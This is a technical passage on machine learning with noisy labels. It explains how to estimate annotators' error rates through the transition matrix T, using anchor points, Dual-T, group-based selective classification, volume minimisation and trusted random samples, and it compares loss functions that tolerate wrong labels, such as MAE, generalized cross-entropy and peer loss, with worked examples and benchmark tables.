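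If an item certainly belongs to class i, its η has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The relation η̃ = Tᵀη then gives η̃ⱼ = Tᵢⱼ, so the annotator distribution for that item is row i of T. In 2016 Tongliang Liu and Dacheng Tao used this fact to estimate error rates in two-class problems, and Patrini and colleagues applied the same idea to many classes. The estimator has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the noisy labels to estimate η̃.
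2. For each class i, find the item with the highest estimated probability of receiving label i.
3. Copy the estimated η̃ of that item into row i of T.

In the running example, the claim that raters accept most often has η̃ = 0.7, which gives the row (0.7, 0.3). The claim they reject most often gives (0.1, 0.9).

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) say in *Dual T* that the second step is proven for two classes but has only empirical support for more, although they also cite a proof for many classes when the noise rate is low enough. The probability of label i is a weighted average of the entries in column i of T, with η as the weights, so it is highest for items of the class with the largest entry in that column. The difficulty is that this class need not be i.

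This can happen even when T is diagonally dominant, as in the bird, dog and cat matrix from the discussion of memorisation. There, the label "dog" is most common on birds (0.45) and the label "cat" is most common on dogs (0.35). The estimator would copy the bird row into both the bird and dog rows, and the dog row into the cat row. The resulting matrix has two identical rows, so it has no inverse. To avoid this, each label must be more common on its own class than on any other, which is a condition on the columns of T. With two classes, it only requires the two error rates to sum to less than one.

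### Irreducibility

Clayton Scott and colleagues had already stated a closely related condition in their 2013 paper *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They call two classes mutually irreducible when neither class's distribution over items is a mixture that includes the other's.

To see the link to anchor points, suppose half of all claims are true and no claim is more than 90% likely to be true. Wherever true claims occur, false claims then have at least a ninth of their density. The distribution of false claims can therefore be written as a mixture that gives the distribution of true claims a weight of at least one ninth, so the classes are not irreducible. Irreducibility also rules out the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues construct, because those alternatives mix one class into the other.

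Irreducibility is slightly weaker than the existence of anchor points. It requires the probability of each class to come arbitrarily close to one, while at an anchor point the probability equals one. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, explain that irreducibility is enough to identify T, and that assuming anchor points exist gives estimates that converge quickly.

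### When the anchor points are missing

The estimator returns a matrix even when anchor points are missing, and nothing in its output indicates that the matrix is wrong. Suppose cautious raters accept 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Some claims are certainly false, but no claim is more than 80% likely to be true. The highest η̃ is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, so the estimated acceptance rate for true claims is 58% instead of 70%.

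Correcting with this estimate gives η/0.8 instead of η, so a claim with η = 0.6 gets 0.75. The classifier now wrongly accepts claims with η between 0.4 and 0.5, whereas before it wrongly rejected those between 0.5 and 0.67.

Xia and colleagues describe the general case. Let L be the matrix whose row i is the clean posterior of the item chosen to represent class i. The estimator returns LT instead of T. Correcting the classifier with LT gives (Lᵀ)⁻¹η, which does not contain T. More careful raters therefore don't reduce the error in the final probabilities, which depends only on how far the chosen items are from certainty.

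They also give a five-class example in which T is only slightly wrong. The true T implies clean probabilities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.30 for the second, third and fourth classes, so the fourth is the most likely. Changing two entries in one row, by a total of 2% relative to the whole matrix, shifts these probabilities to 0.27, 0.28 and 0.26, and the classifier now chooses the third class. The classes were nearly tied, so the mistake matters little for this item, but a hard dataset may contain many such items.

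### When the classifier estimates η̃ badly

Even when anchor points exist, the estimator relies on the classifier's output for a single item per class. It uses the item with the most extreme output, which favours items whose probability the classifier has overestimated. If an overconfident network predicts a 99% chance that raters accept some claim, the estimated acceptance rate for true claims becomes 99%. Such an estimate is close to the identity matrix, so correcting with it changes almost nothing.

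*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* bounds the estimator's error. For row j of T, no entry is wrong by more than

C(R₀ + ε) + e, where C = 2/(Tⱼⱼ − maxₗ≠ⱼ Tₗⱼ).

R₀ measures how far the purest item of class j is from certainty, and is zero if there is an anchor point. ε is the loss from choosing an item other than the best one, and e is the classifier's error about η̃ at the chosen item. C is 3.3 for the cautious raters and 40 for raters who accept 50% of true claims and 45% of false ones. The bound can be very loose. In the example with no claim above 80%, it allows an error of 0.67, but the actual error is 0.12.

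The last term shrinks very slowly as data grow, because estimating a probability at one point requires many similar items, and items with many features have few close neighbours. In the worst case the error falls as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probability varies. With ten features and α = 1, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an average over a fixed group of items.

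On CIFAR-10, Patrini and colleagues guarded against outliers by taking the item at the 97th percentile instead of the most extreme one. On CIFAR-100, they used the most extreme item. Yao and colleagues object that choosing the percentile requires clean data or prior knowledge.

Their own method, Dual-T, treats the network's predicted label as an intermediate class between the true class and the rater's label. It splits T, the table of the raters' error rates, into two tables instead of reading T directly from the network's probabilities. The first table gives the probability of each predicted label for each true class, read from the network's output at the anchor points. The second gives the probability of each rater label for each predicted label, found by counting. Multiplying the tables gives T. Counting is more reliable than estimating probabilities for single items, because each count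 covers many items.

Suppose every claim is clearly true or clearly false, and the network ranks them correctly but is overconfident. It predicts that raters accept true claims with probability 0.97 and false ones with probability 0.02, and the ordinary estimator would use these as the acceptance rates. Dual-T also uses the label counts, in which raters accept 70% of the claims the network classifies as true and 10% of those it classifies as false. It estimates a rate of 0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.68 for true claims and 0.11 for false ones, close to the correct rates of 0.7 and 0.1.

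The multiplication is valid only if the true class gives no further information about the rater's label once the predicted label is known. Yao and colleagues note that this holds when the predicted labels are identical to the raters' labels, and that the mismatch between them is the main source of error. Dual-T also works best with overconfident networks, the kind it was designed for. If the network in the example had learned η̃ perfectly and output 0.7 and 0.1, Dual-T would count the raters' mistakes twice and report 0.52 and 0.16.

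Yao and colleagues prove that Dual-T has a smaller error than the ordinary estimator, but only by assuming that its two sources of error together are no larger than the ordinary estimator's error in η̃. The proof therefore adds little to the intuition that counting is easier. Their experiments are more informative. Dual-T estimated T more accurately on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On CIFAR-100, it could be less accurate when the sample was small, because there were too few images per class for reliable counts.

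They also used both estimates of T for forward correction. On Fashion-MNIST with pair noise, where 45% of the labels in each class are moved to one other class, Dual-T raised accuracy from 82.5% to 91.9%. On Clothing1M it raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.2%.

### Estimating T from groups of items

The 2026 *Selective Classification* paper replaces the single most extreme item with a group. For each class j, it looks for the group of items in which label j is most common, among groups that contain at least a share γ of the data. It uses the label frequencies in that group as row j of T. This is a form of selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Here the classifier only has to pick out items that it is confident belong to class j.

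Choosing the share γ involves a trade-off. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 labelled claims whose η is spread evenly from 0 to 1, if the method ranked them perfectly. The correct acceptance rate for true claims is 0.70.

| Share of claims in the group | Labels in the group | Average estimate | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.70 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.69 | 0.021 |
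| 20% | 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.011 |

A small group contains almost only true claims but too few labels, while a large group includes many uncertain claims, which lower the estimate.

The theorem assumes that the noise is class-conditional, that the labels are independent samples, and that each label is more common on its own class than on any other. With probability at least 1 − δ, no entry in row j is then wrong by more than

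C(R_γ + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ)/m),

where K is the number of classes, m is the number of items in the group, and C is the same factor as before. R_γ is the lowest share of items from other classes that any group of the required size could have, and ε is how much worse than the best possible group the chosen one is. The paper calls this, to its authors' knowledge, the first guarantee for estimating T from a finite sample.

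The guarantee still holds without anchor points, but R_γ stays above zero however small the group is, and the estimate keeps a bias that more data cannot remove. When anchor points do exist, how fast the estimate converges depends on how common nearly certain items are. For the evenly spread claims in the table, the error falls as n^(−1/3) under the paper's formula, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

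The paper gives two ways of finding the groups. One trains a classifier to separate label j from the others and accepts the items with the highest scores. This only requires the classifier to rank the items correctly. The other trains classifiers with different penalties for declining to answer and keeps the one whose accepted group has the highest share of label j. In experiments on images of letters and on MNIST, the errors of both methods fell steadily as data increased, while the error of the anchor-point estimator levelled off. Both methods' errors fell at about the same rate as that of a benchmark that started from the true T and used features from a network trained on clean labels.

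To choose the group size, the paper recommends plotting the share of label j against the number of accepted items. On CIFAR-10 the share fluctuates at first, settles on a plateau close to the true value, and then drops when items from other classes enter. The best group is the largest one on the plateau. The plateau exists because many photographs in CIFAR-10 are nearly certain to belong to one class. For the evenly spread claims, the share would decline steadily without a plateau. The paper also warns that the method takes a lot of computation with many classes and may struggle with rare ones.

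### Replacing the anchor-point assumption

Better estimates of η̃ do not help if no item is certain. Xia and colleagues propose T-Revision for this case. It starts with the anchor-point estimate, treating the most extreme items as anchor points whether or not they are, and adds an adjustment ΔT that it learns together with the classifier.

The training loss weights each label by its predicted clean probability divided by its predicted noisy probability. For a claim with η = 0.6 under the cautious raters, a "true" label gets a weight of 0.6/0.46 = 1.30 and a "false" label gets 0.4/0.54 = 0.74. Averaged over the raters' answers, the weighted loss equals the clean loss, as in backward correction, but this method does not invert T or use negative weights.

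Xia and colleagues reason that a good T should make the estimated clean loss small, but the estimate is only valid if T is already right. If η̃ is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.7 and the classifier fits the raters' answers exactly, the estimated loss is 0.50 under the cautious-rater explanation and 0.61 under the perfect-rater one. Minimising the loss therefore favours the explanation in which claims are more certain, even if the raters are perfect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, note that T-Revision and similar methods have no theoretical guarantee.

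Li and colleagues propose volume minimisation, a method with such a guarantee. Since η̃ = Tᵀη, each item's annotator distribution is a weighted average of the rows of T. With three classes, the rows are the corners of a triangle, and every item's η̃ lies inside it. Many triangles could enclose the same items, and volume minimisation chooses the smallest. Their system, VolMinNet, learns T and the classifier together by minimising the forward-corrected loss plus a small multiple of log det T, where the determinant measures the size of the triangle.

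The method recovers T and η, given enough data, if the clean posteriors are sufficiently scattered. The definition has two parts. Let C be the number of classes, and let cone(H) be the set of all vectors that one can build by adding non-negative multiples of the items' clean posteriors. First, cone(H) must include every vector v with

v₁ + … + v_C ≥ √(C − 1) ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Second, cone(H) must not fit inside the cone formed by any other set of perpendicular axes, apart from a reordering of the original ones.

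With three classes, each clean posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The first condition requires the region spanned by the items to contain the largest circle that fits inside this triangle. The circle touches each side at its midpoint, so some items must have zero probability of belonging to one class. It doesn't reach the corners, so no item's class has to be certain. For example, a dataset meets both conditions if it contains items with posterior (0.8, 0.2, 0) and with every rearrangement of those numbers, even if no item is more than 80% likely to belong to any class.

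### True or false claims

The condition is much stricter with two classes. Setting C = 2 gives v₁ + v₂ ≥ ‖v‖. The left side must be non-negative, so we can square both sides to get v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + v₂² ≥ v₁² + v₂², which means v₁v₂ ≥ 0. Since the sum and product of the entries are both non-negative, each entry must be too. The first condition therefore requires cone(H) to contain every vector with non-negative entries, including (1, 0) and (0, 1).

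If every claim has some chance of being false, every non-negative combination of them has a positive second entry, so none can equal (1, 0). The data must therefore include a claim that is certainly true and, by the same argument, one that is certainly false. Conversely, two such claims are enough to satisfy both conditions. With two classes, being sufficiently scattered is therefore the same as having anchor points. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who state that their condition is weaker than the anchor-point assumption when C is greater than two.

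With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment between the acceptance rates for false and true claims. The shortest segment that covers η̃ from 0.1 to 0.7 runs from 0.1 to 0.7, which matches the anchor-point estimate. For judging whether claims are true, volume minimisation therefore needs the same assumption about the data as the anchor-point estimator, although it may estimate T more reliably because it does not depend on a single item.

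Its advantage in many-class problems can be large. Li and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, then repeated the test after removing the 10% of images in each class that seemed most certain. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | All images | Most certain 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correction with the anchor-point estimate | 77.4 | 53.9 |
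| T-Revision | 78.9 | 54.0 |
| Dual-T | 76.5 | 65.2 |
| VolMinNet | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Results for the first two methods varied by more than ten points between runs after the removal. The test is also only partial, since many of the remaining images are probably still nearly certain. On Clothing1M, VolMinNet reached 72.4% compared with 69.9% for forward correction, but it mostly did worse than uncorrected training on the clinical datasets mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues believe the estimate of η̃ limits their method's performance.

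If no claim is certain, another assumption is needed. Zhang and colleagues assume that η follows a logistic curve, so that the log-odds of a claim being true are a weighted sum of known features. The raters' errors narrow the range of this curve. With the cautious raters, η̃ would flatten out at 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1. These limits can be inferred from the bend in the observed part of the curve, even if no claim reaches them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error rates can be identified this way without anchor points, as long as none of the features is redundant, and they extend the result to more than two classes.

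The bend can give very little information about the error rates. Suppose η runs only from 0.2 to 0.8, so that η̃ runs from 0.22 to 0.58 under the cautious raters. A plain logistic curve, which corresponds to perfect raters, can match the η̃ curve at both ends of this range and stay within 0.02 of it in between. Telling the two apart takes a lot of data, and a poor choice of features could easily cause a difference of that size. Zhang and colleagues report results close to those of a method given the truth, in simulations and on real data.

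### Labels from a trusted source

If experts check a small random sample of claims that the raters have also judged, one can estimate T by counting how often the raters were wrong, without assumptions about certainty or curves. Suppose the experts check 200 claims and half are true. The estimated acceptance rate then has a standard error of about 0.05 for true claims and about 0.03 for false ones. These estimates put the best cut-off at 0.40, give or take 0.03, while noisy labels alone, even an unlimited number, could only place it between 0.35 and 0.55.

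Collecting several raters' answers to each claim can also help identify T, but it requires assumptions about how the raters' errors relate to each other.

In 2018 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed gold loss correction, which combines noisy and trusted labels. It trains a network on the noisy labels, then averages the network's outputs over the trusted items in each true class to estimate that class's row of T. A new network then trains on both sets, with forward correction for the noisy labels and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones. The trusted items don't need noisy labels.

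This averaging works when each item determines its true class, as with clear photographs, but it gives a biased estimate when the items are uncertain. For example, if the cautious raters label claims with η spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true claims have an average η of 2/3. The network's average output is 0.5 for the true claims and 0.3 for the false ones. The estimated acceptance rates would then be 50% for true claims and 30% for false ones, and the correction would turn η = 0.6 into 0.8. Counting the raters' own answers on the trusted claims avoids this bias.

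### Why the trusted sample should be random

Organisations often ask experts to check only the labels that look important or doubtful, which can badly distort an estimate of T. Suppose the cautious raters judge 1,000 claims, half of them true.

| | Rater answers "true" | Rater answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 350 | 150 |
| Claim is false | 50 | 450 |

The experts check all 400 accepted claims, because the organisation intends to publish them, and a random tenth of the 600 rejected claims. They should find 365 true claims, of which the raters rejected 15, and 95 false ones, of which the raters accepted 50. If we calculated error rates directly from these counts, we would conclude that the raters reject 4% of true claims and accept 53% of false ones, but the correct rates are 30% and 10%.

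The experts chose which rejections to check at random, with a known probability of one in ten, so each checked rejection can count ten times. This restores the 150 and 450 in the table and gives the correct rates. If the experts had checked no rejections, there would be nothing to reweight, and the raters would appear never to reject a true claim. If they had checked the rejections that looked suspicious, nobody would know how many times to count each one.

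Choosing claims by their content is less harmful. If the noise is class-conditional, the experts could check claims on a single topic and still estimate T correctly, because the raters' error rates are the same for every topic. That assumption rarely holds exactly. A random sample is safer because it averages the error rates over the mix of items in the data.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) applies the same principle to a common arrangement in which even the checks contain errors. A program labels every item, two people label a random subset, and an expert decides a random subset of those. The method corrects statistics computed from the labels, such as how strongly a feature is associated with the label, rather than estimating T. At each stage, it predicts the better label from the cheaper ones, then corrects the prediction by the expert's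 disagreement with it, divided by the probability that the expert would see the item. The result is right on average even if the prediction is poor, as long as the probabilities are known and above zero.

In a test of the method on 50,000 simulated items, people checked 10% of the items and an expert settled the labels for 10% to 25% of those. The true value of the statistic was 1. Estimates that used only the program's labels, one person's labels or the majority vote of the two people were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The majority vote did not help because both people tended to err on the same difficult items. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

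Estimating from the expert's labels alone was also unbiased but less precise. Its typical error was 21% larger when the people's labels were good, 11% larger in a more realistic setting, and 1% larger when they were poor. The results were similar on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had judged for personal attacks. The true labels of these comments are unknown, so Chew and Williams used the judgements of a separate group of crowdworkers as the standard.

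An expert's time is most useful on items where the other labellers disagree, and the method allows experts to see these more often. Chew and Williams warn against skipping the items that people agree on, because the experts could then never discover the errors that everyone makes. They also recommend recording the selection probabilities when the labels are collected, since they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

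Random selection cannot correct the experts' own errors. In further simulations by Chew and Williams, any bias in the expert's decisions carried over into the corrected estimates. They define the true label as the one that the chosen procedure for expert review would produce, so when experts are systematically wrong on a question, the method recovers the experts' opinion.

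## Loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels

The corrections so far all use T, and estimating T takes either trusted labels or an assumption about the data. A robust loss doesn't need T. Under some kinds of noise, the same classifier minimises the loss on both noisy and clean labels, so training can treat the noisy labels as correct. Robust losses are easy to try because only the loss changes. However, most recover only the most likely label, and few work well when the errors are asymmetric.

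### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for all the possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction:

Σⱼ ℓ(p̂, j) = C.

This is a property of the loss, and is separate from symmetric noise.

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is written as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The result is 2 − 2p̂ⱼ, where p̂ⱼ is the predicted probability of the recorded class j. Since the probabilities sum to one, the losses for the K possible labels always total 2K − 2. For a claim that is true or false, the two losses are 2 − 2p̂ and 2p̂, which total 2. For cross-entropy, the total is 1.39 at p̂ = 0.5 and 4.62 at p̂ = 0.99, so cross-entropy is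 not symmetric.

Suppose the noise is symmetric, with error rate δ. If a prediction has loss ℓ on the correct label, its losses on the wrong labels add up to C − ℓ. The average loss on the noisy label is therefore

(1 − δ)ℓ + (δ/(K − 1))(C − ℓ) = Cδ/(K − 1) + (1 − δK/(K − 1))ℓ.

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the factor multiplying ℓ is positive when δ is below (K − 1)/K. Averaged over all items, the noisy loss is therefore the clean loss rescaled and shifted, so the same classifier minimises both.

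For a claim with η = 0.6, the average MAE under clean labels is 1.2 − 0.4p̂. If raters mislabel 20% of each class, it becomes 1.12 − 0.24p̂, which equals 0.4 + 0.6(1.2 − 0.4p̂), matching the formula. Both averages are lowest at p̂ = 1.

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same limit on δ if the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent η̃. The theorem for symmetric losses does not require a flexible model. In any set of classifiers, the wrong labels do not change which one is best.

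### Convex losses and simple models

This difference matters for simple models. Boosting, for example, combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, and usually chooses the weights by minimising a convex loss (one whose graph never curves downwards, which makes the minimum easy to find). In 2008 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that symmetric noise can make this procedure fail. Their theorem, restated in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), covers every noise rate between 0 and 1/2 and a broad family of convex losses that includes two-class cross-entropy. For each combination of noise rate and loss, there is a dataset that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, but the vote that minimises the loss on the noisy labels does no better than guessing.

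*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains the failure using an example from Long and Servedio. Each item has 21 features, and a simple majority of the features always gives the right class. In a quarter of the items all 21 features agree with the class, and in the rest only 11 do. When noise flips the label of an item from the first group, every feature contradicts the recorded label, so the majority vote has a very large loss on that item. Minimising the total loss moves the weights away from the majority vote to reduce these few large losses, which misclassifies two thirds of the items with narrow majorities, or half of all items.

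The theorem's proof depends on the model being a weighted vote. Later papers often omit this condition and overstate the theorem as a claim that convex losses are not robust to symmetric noise, as the quotations in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) show.

One convex loss, the unhinged loss, is symmetric. Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues proposed it in 2015. It equals 1 − z, where z is the classifier's score for the recorded label, and it falls without limit as z grows. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, point out that Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no lower limit.

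Symmetry only ensures that the noise does not change which classifier minimises the loss, and that classifier may be poor even with clean labels. For a linear classifier with weights of fixed length, the unhinged loss is lowest when the weights point along the average of the training items, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Symmetric noise shortens this average without changing its direction. But suppose 60% of the items, after this multiplication, are (−1, 2) and 40% are (10, 0). The weights (1, 1) classify every item correctly, while weights along the average, (3.4, 1.2), misclassify the 60%.

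### Lopsided errors

Ghosh and colleagues prove a second theorem for class-conditional noise, but it needs more conditions. T must be diagonally dominant, and the loss on any single label must lie between 0 and C/(K − 1), as it does for MAE. The lowest possible average loss on clean data must also be zero. This is hard to meet, because it requires every item to determine its class and the model to classify every item correctly with full confidence.

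The cautious raters of the running example, who accept 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones, show what happens otherwise. If every claim is certainly true or certainly false, MAE and ordinary training both give the right answer. But for a claim with η = 0.6, raters answer "true" 46% of the time, so the average MAE is 0.92 + 0.16p̂. This is lowest at p̂ = 0, so the classifier rejects a claim that is probably true. Training with cross-entropy leads to the same mistake.

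The paper also covers noise whose rate varies between items, with all wrong labels still equally likely. If the lowest clean loss is ρ instead of zero, training on the noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − Kδ/(K − 1)), where δ is now the highest error rate on any item. With two classes, this bound is about 1.7ρ when δ is 20% and 5ρ when δ is 40%.

Ghosh and colleagues tested MAE with artificial noise on images and text, including RCV1, a collection of news stories in 50 categories. For the class-conditional column, they drew a random, diagonally dominant T.

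| Dataset | Loss | Clean labels | 60% symmetric noise | Class-conditional noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| MNIST | MAE | 99.2 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| RCV1 | Cross-entropy | 91.3 | 79.1 | 74.2 |
| RCV1 | MAE | 87.3 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 78.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

With unlimited data, cross-entropy would also choose the right class under 60% symmetric noise. Its low scores are therefore probably due to memorisation, which MAE seems to slow down. The good results under class-conditional noise fit the theorem, since the class of most handwritten digits is clear.

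### What symmetric losses discard

The average MAE on an item is 2 − 2Σⱼ η̃ⱼp̂ⱼ. A classifier minimises this by putting all its probability on the label with the highest η̃ⱼ. Even with perfect labels, a claim that is 60% likely to be true and one that is 99% likely both get an output of 1. Ghosh and colleagues state in an appendix that the class probabilities themselves are the minimiser. That would be correct if the loss were the distance from the prediction to the probabilities, but it is the average distance from the prediction to individual labels.

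Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that symmetric losses for two classes have this problem in general. If such a loss is suitable for classification, its best score for an item depends only on whether η is above or below one half. The squared and logistic losses are not symmetric, and η can be recovered from their scores. They conclude that symmetric losses are a poor choice for tasks that need confidence, such as when the classifier may decline to answer. Someone who wants to accept claims only above η = 0.75, because publishing a false claim is harmful, can't do so with the output of a classifier trained with MAE.

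Symmetric losses can still be used to train a classifier to rank items, by training it on pairs to score an item labeled "true" higher than one labeled "false". Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that, with a symmetric loss, the best ranking for noisy labels is also the best for clean ones. This holds under class-conditional noise, even if the error rates are unknown. If half the claims that the cautious raters judge are true, then 87.5% of the claims they accept and 25% of those they reject are true. The ranking loss on their labels is then 0.625 (the difference between those shares) times the loss on clean labels, plus a constant.

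The same result holds for the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on true and false claims. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) traces it to Menon and colleagues, who proved it for the loss that counts errors, and to van Rooyen and colleagues, who extended it to every symmetric loss.

In one experiment by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 65% of the items with positive labels and 45% of those with negative labels were really positive. On a spam dataset, a small network reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% with the symmetric sigmoid loss (half of MAE in the two-class case) and 84.1% with the unhinged loss, compared with 72.6% with the logistic loss. With deeper networks on images, the unhinged loss gave very poor balanced accuracy, possibly because it has no lower bound.

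### Slow training and generalized cross-entropy

Networks can be very slow to learn with MAE. A network computes its probabilities from a score for each class, and training changes these scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the recorded label has probability p, the slope for that label's score is 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under MAE, when MAE is defined as 1 − p. At the start of training with 100 classes, p is about 0.01, so the slopes are about 0.99 and 0.0099. The small slope also helps make MAE robust, because a wrong label that the network considers unlikely has little influence on training.

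Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured the cost on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% accuracy after 7 epochs, while the best result for MAE over 2,000 epochs was 38.29%. They propose a compromise called generalized cross-entropy:

ℓ(p̂, j) = (1 − p̂ⱼ^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals 1 − p̂ⱼ at q = 1. With their usual choice of q = 0.7, the slope in the example above is 0.039.

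To find the best prediction for unlimited data, one maximises Σⱼ η̃ⱼp̂ⱼ^q while keeping the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, η̃ⱼp̂ⱼ^(q−1) has the same value for every class, so p̂ⱼ is proportional to η̃ⱼ^(1/(1−q)). For q = 0.7 the exponent is 10/3. The running claim has η̃ = 0.46, which gives

0.46^(10/3) / (0.46^(10/3) + 0.54^(10/3)) = 0.075/0.203 ≈ 0.37.

The next table shows what each loss would give with unlimited labels from the cautious raters.

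| Probability the claim is true (η) | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1 |

Generalized cross-entropy pushes the output further in whichever direction the raters lean. This moves it closer to η when a claim is certainly true or false, but further away for the claim with η = 0.6. The most likely label never changes, so the loss does not correct the raters' bias. Unlike MAE, it preserves the information in η̃, because raising each output to the power 0.3 and rescaling to sum to one recovers η̃, which T can then convert into η.

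Zhang and Sabuncu bound the damage from symmetric noise. With ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, minimizing the loss on noisy labels gives a clean loss at most 0.11 above the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1.43. Their experiments also included forward correction with the true T.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional | CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% class-conditional |
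|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.1 | 80.1 | 37.4 | 42.7 |
| MAE | 64.2 | 45.5 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 82.5 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 47.2 |
| Forward correction, true T | 79.1 | 88.1 | 44.6 | 70.8 |

Generalized cross-entropy did better than forward correction under symmetric noise but much worse under class-conditional noise, where knowing the noise transition matrix T helps most. On CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise, generalized cross-entropy did even worse than ordinary cross-entropy.

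A network can still lower a robust loss by memorising wrong labels. For an item with a single label, MAE and generalized cross-entropy are both lowest when the network gives that label probability 1. These losses can only delay memorisation, and the length of the delay depends on the training set-up. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained a shallower network without data augmentation for 100 epochs, with 40% of the labels wrong, generalized cross-entropy ended at 64.8% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for cross-entropy and 74.3% for MAE. A truncated version of generalized cross-entropy, which leaves out any label whose predicted probability is below 0.5, reached 79.1%.

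### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, try to handle lopsided errors without knowing the error rates. They borrow from peer prediction, a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. For each item n, training picks two other items, a and b, at random and computes

ℓ(prediction for n, label of n) − ℓ(prediction for a, label of b).

The subtracted term pairs a prediction with an unrelated label, so it measures the loss a classifier would have if its predictions had nothing to do with the items. A classifier that answers "false" to everything has the same average loss in both terms, so the difference between them is zero.

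Liu and Guo prove that, when label noise is class-conditional, the expected peer loss on noisy labels equals the expected peer loss on clean labels multiplied by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the error rates on true and false claims. If the two rates sum to less than one, this factor is positive, so minimising the expected loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones.

Suppose half of all claims are true, so the cautious raters accept 40% overall. Accepting the claim with η = 0.6 contradicts 54% of its own labels and 60% of random labels, so it scores 0.54 − 0.60 = −0.06. Rejecting it scores 0.46 − 0.40 = +0.06. The classifier chooses the lower score and correctly accepts the claim, without an estimate of the raters' error rates.

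The result depends heavily on the assumption that half the claims are true. When ℓ counts errors, minimising peer loss amounts to minimising the balanced error rate, and the classifier accepts every claim whose η̃ is above the raters' overall acceptance rate. If only 30% of claims were true, raters would accept 28% overall, and the classifier would accept every claim with η above 0.3. Liu and Guo bound the resulting increase in the error rate by the difference between the shares of true and false claims. Here the bound is 0.4, which is too loose to be much help.

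They can correct for the imbalance by multiplying the subtracted peer term by a weight, 0.45 in this example, but computing the weight requires the error rates. In their experiments, they tuned the weight on a validation set with noisy labels. This is hard to justify in theory, because with enough data the weight that best predicts noisy labels is zero, which removes the peer term.

Peer loss also discards probabilities. If ℓ is cross-entropy and r is the share of "true" labels in the data, the expected peer loss on a claim is −(η̃ − r) log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). For any claim with η̃ above r, the loss keeps falling as p̂ approaches 1.

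Liu and Guo tested small networks on standard two-class datasets. On a dataset of DNA sequences with equally common classes and label error rates of 20% on one class and 40% on the other, peer loss reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for backward correction with the true error rates and 71.4% for plain cross-entropy. On a dataset of image segments with the same error rates, backward correction did better than peer loss, by 86.2% to 83.6% when the classes were equally common and 75.5% to 67.2% when they were not. The results with more than two classes are preliminary. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, peer loss reached 83.8% and cross-entropy 82.1%.

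### Recent work on robust losses

Much recent research looks for losses that are easier to train with than MAE but almost as robust. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that any loss is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label, which is the average loss over all labels. For cross-entropy, the symmetric part is a many-class version of the unhinged loss, equal to the average score of all classes minus the score of the recorded class. The paper also proves that this is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never rises with the recorded class's score.

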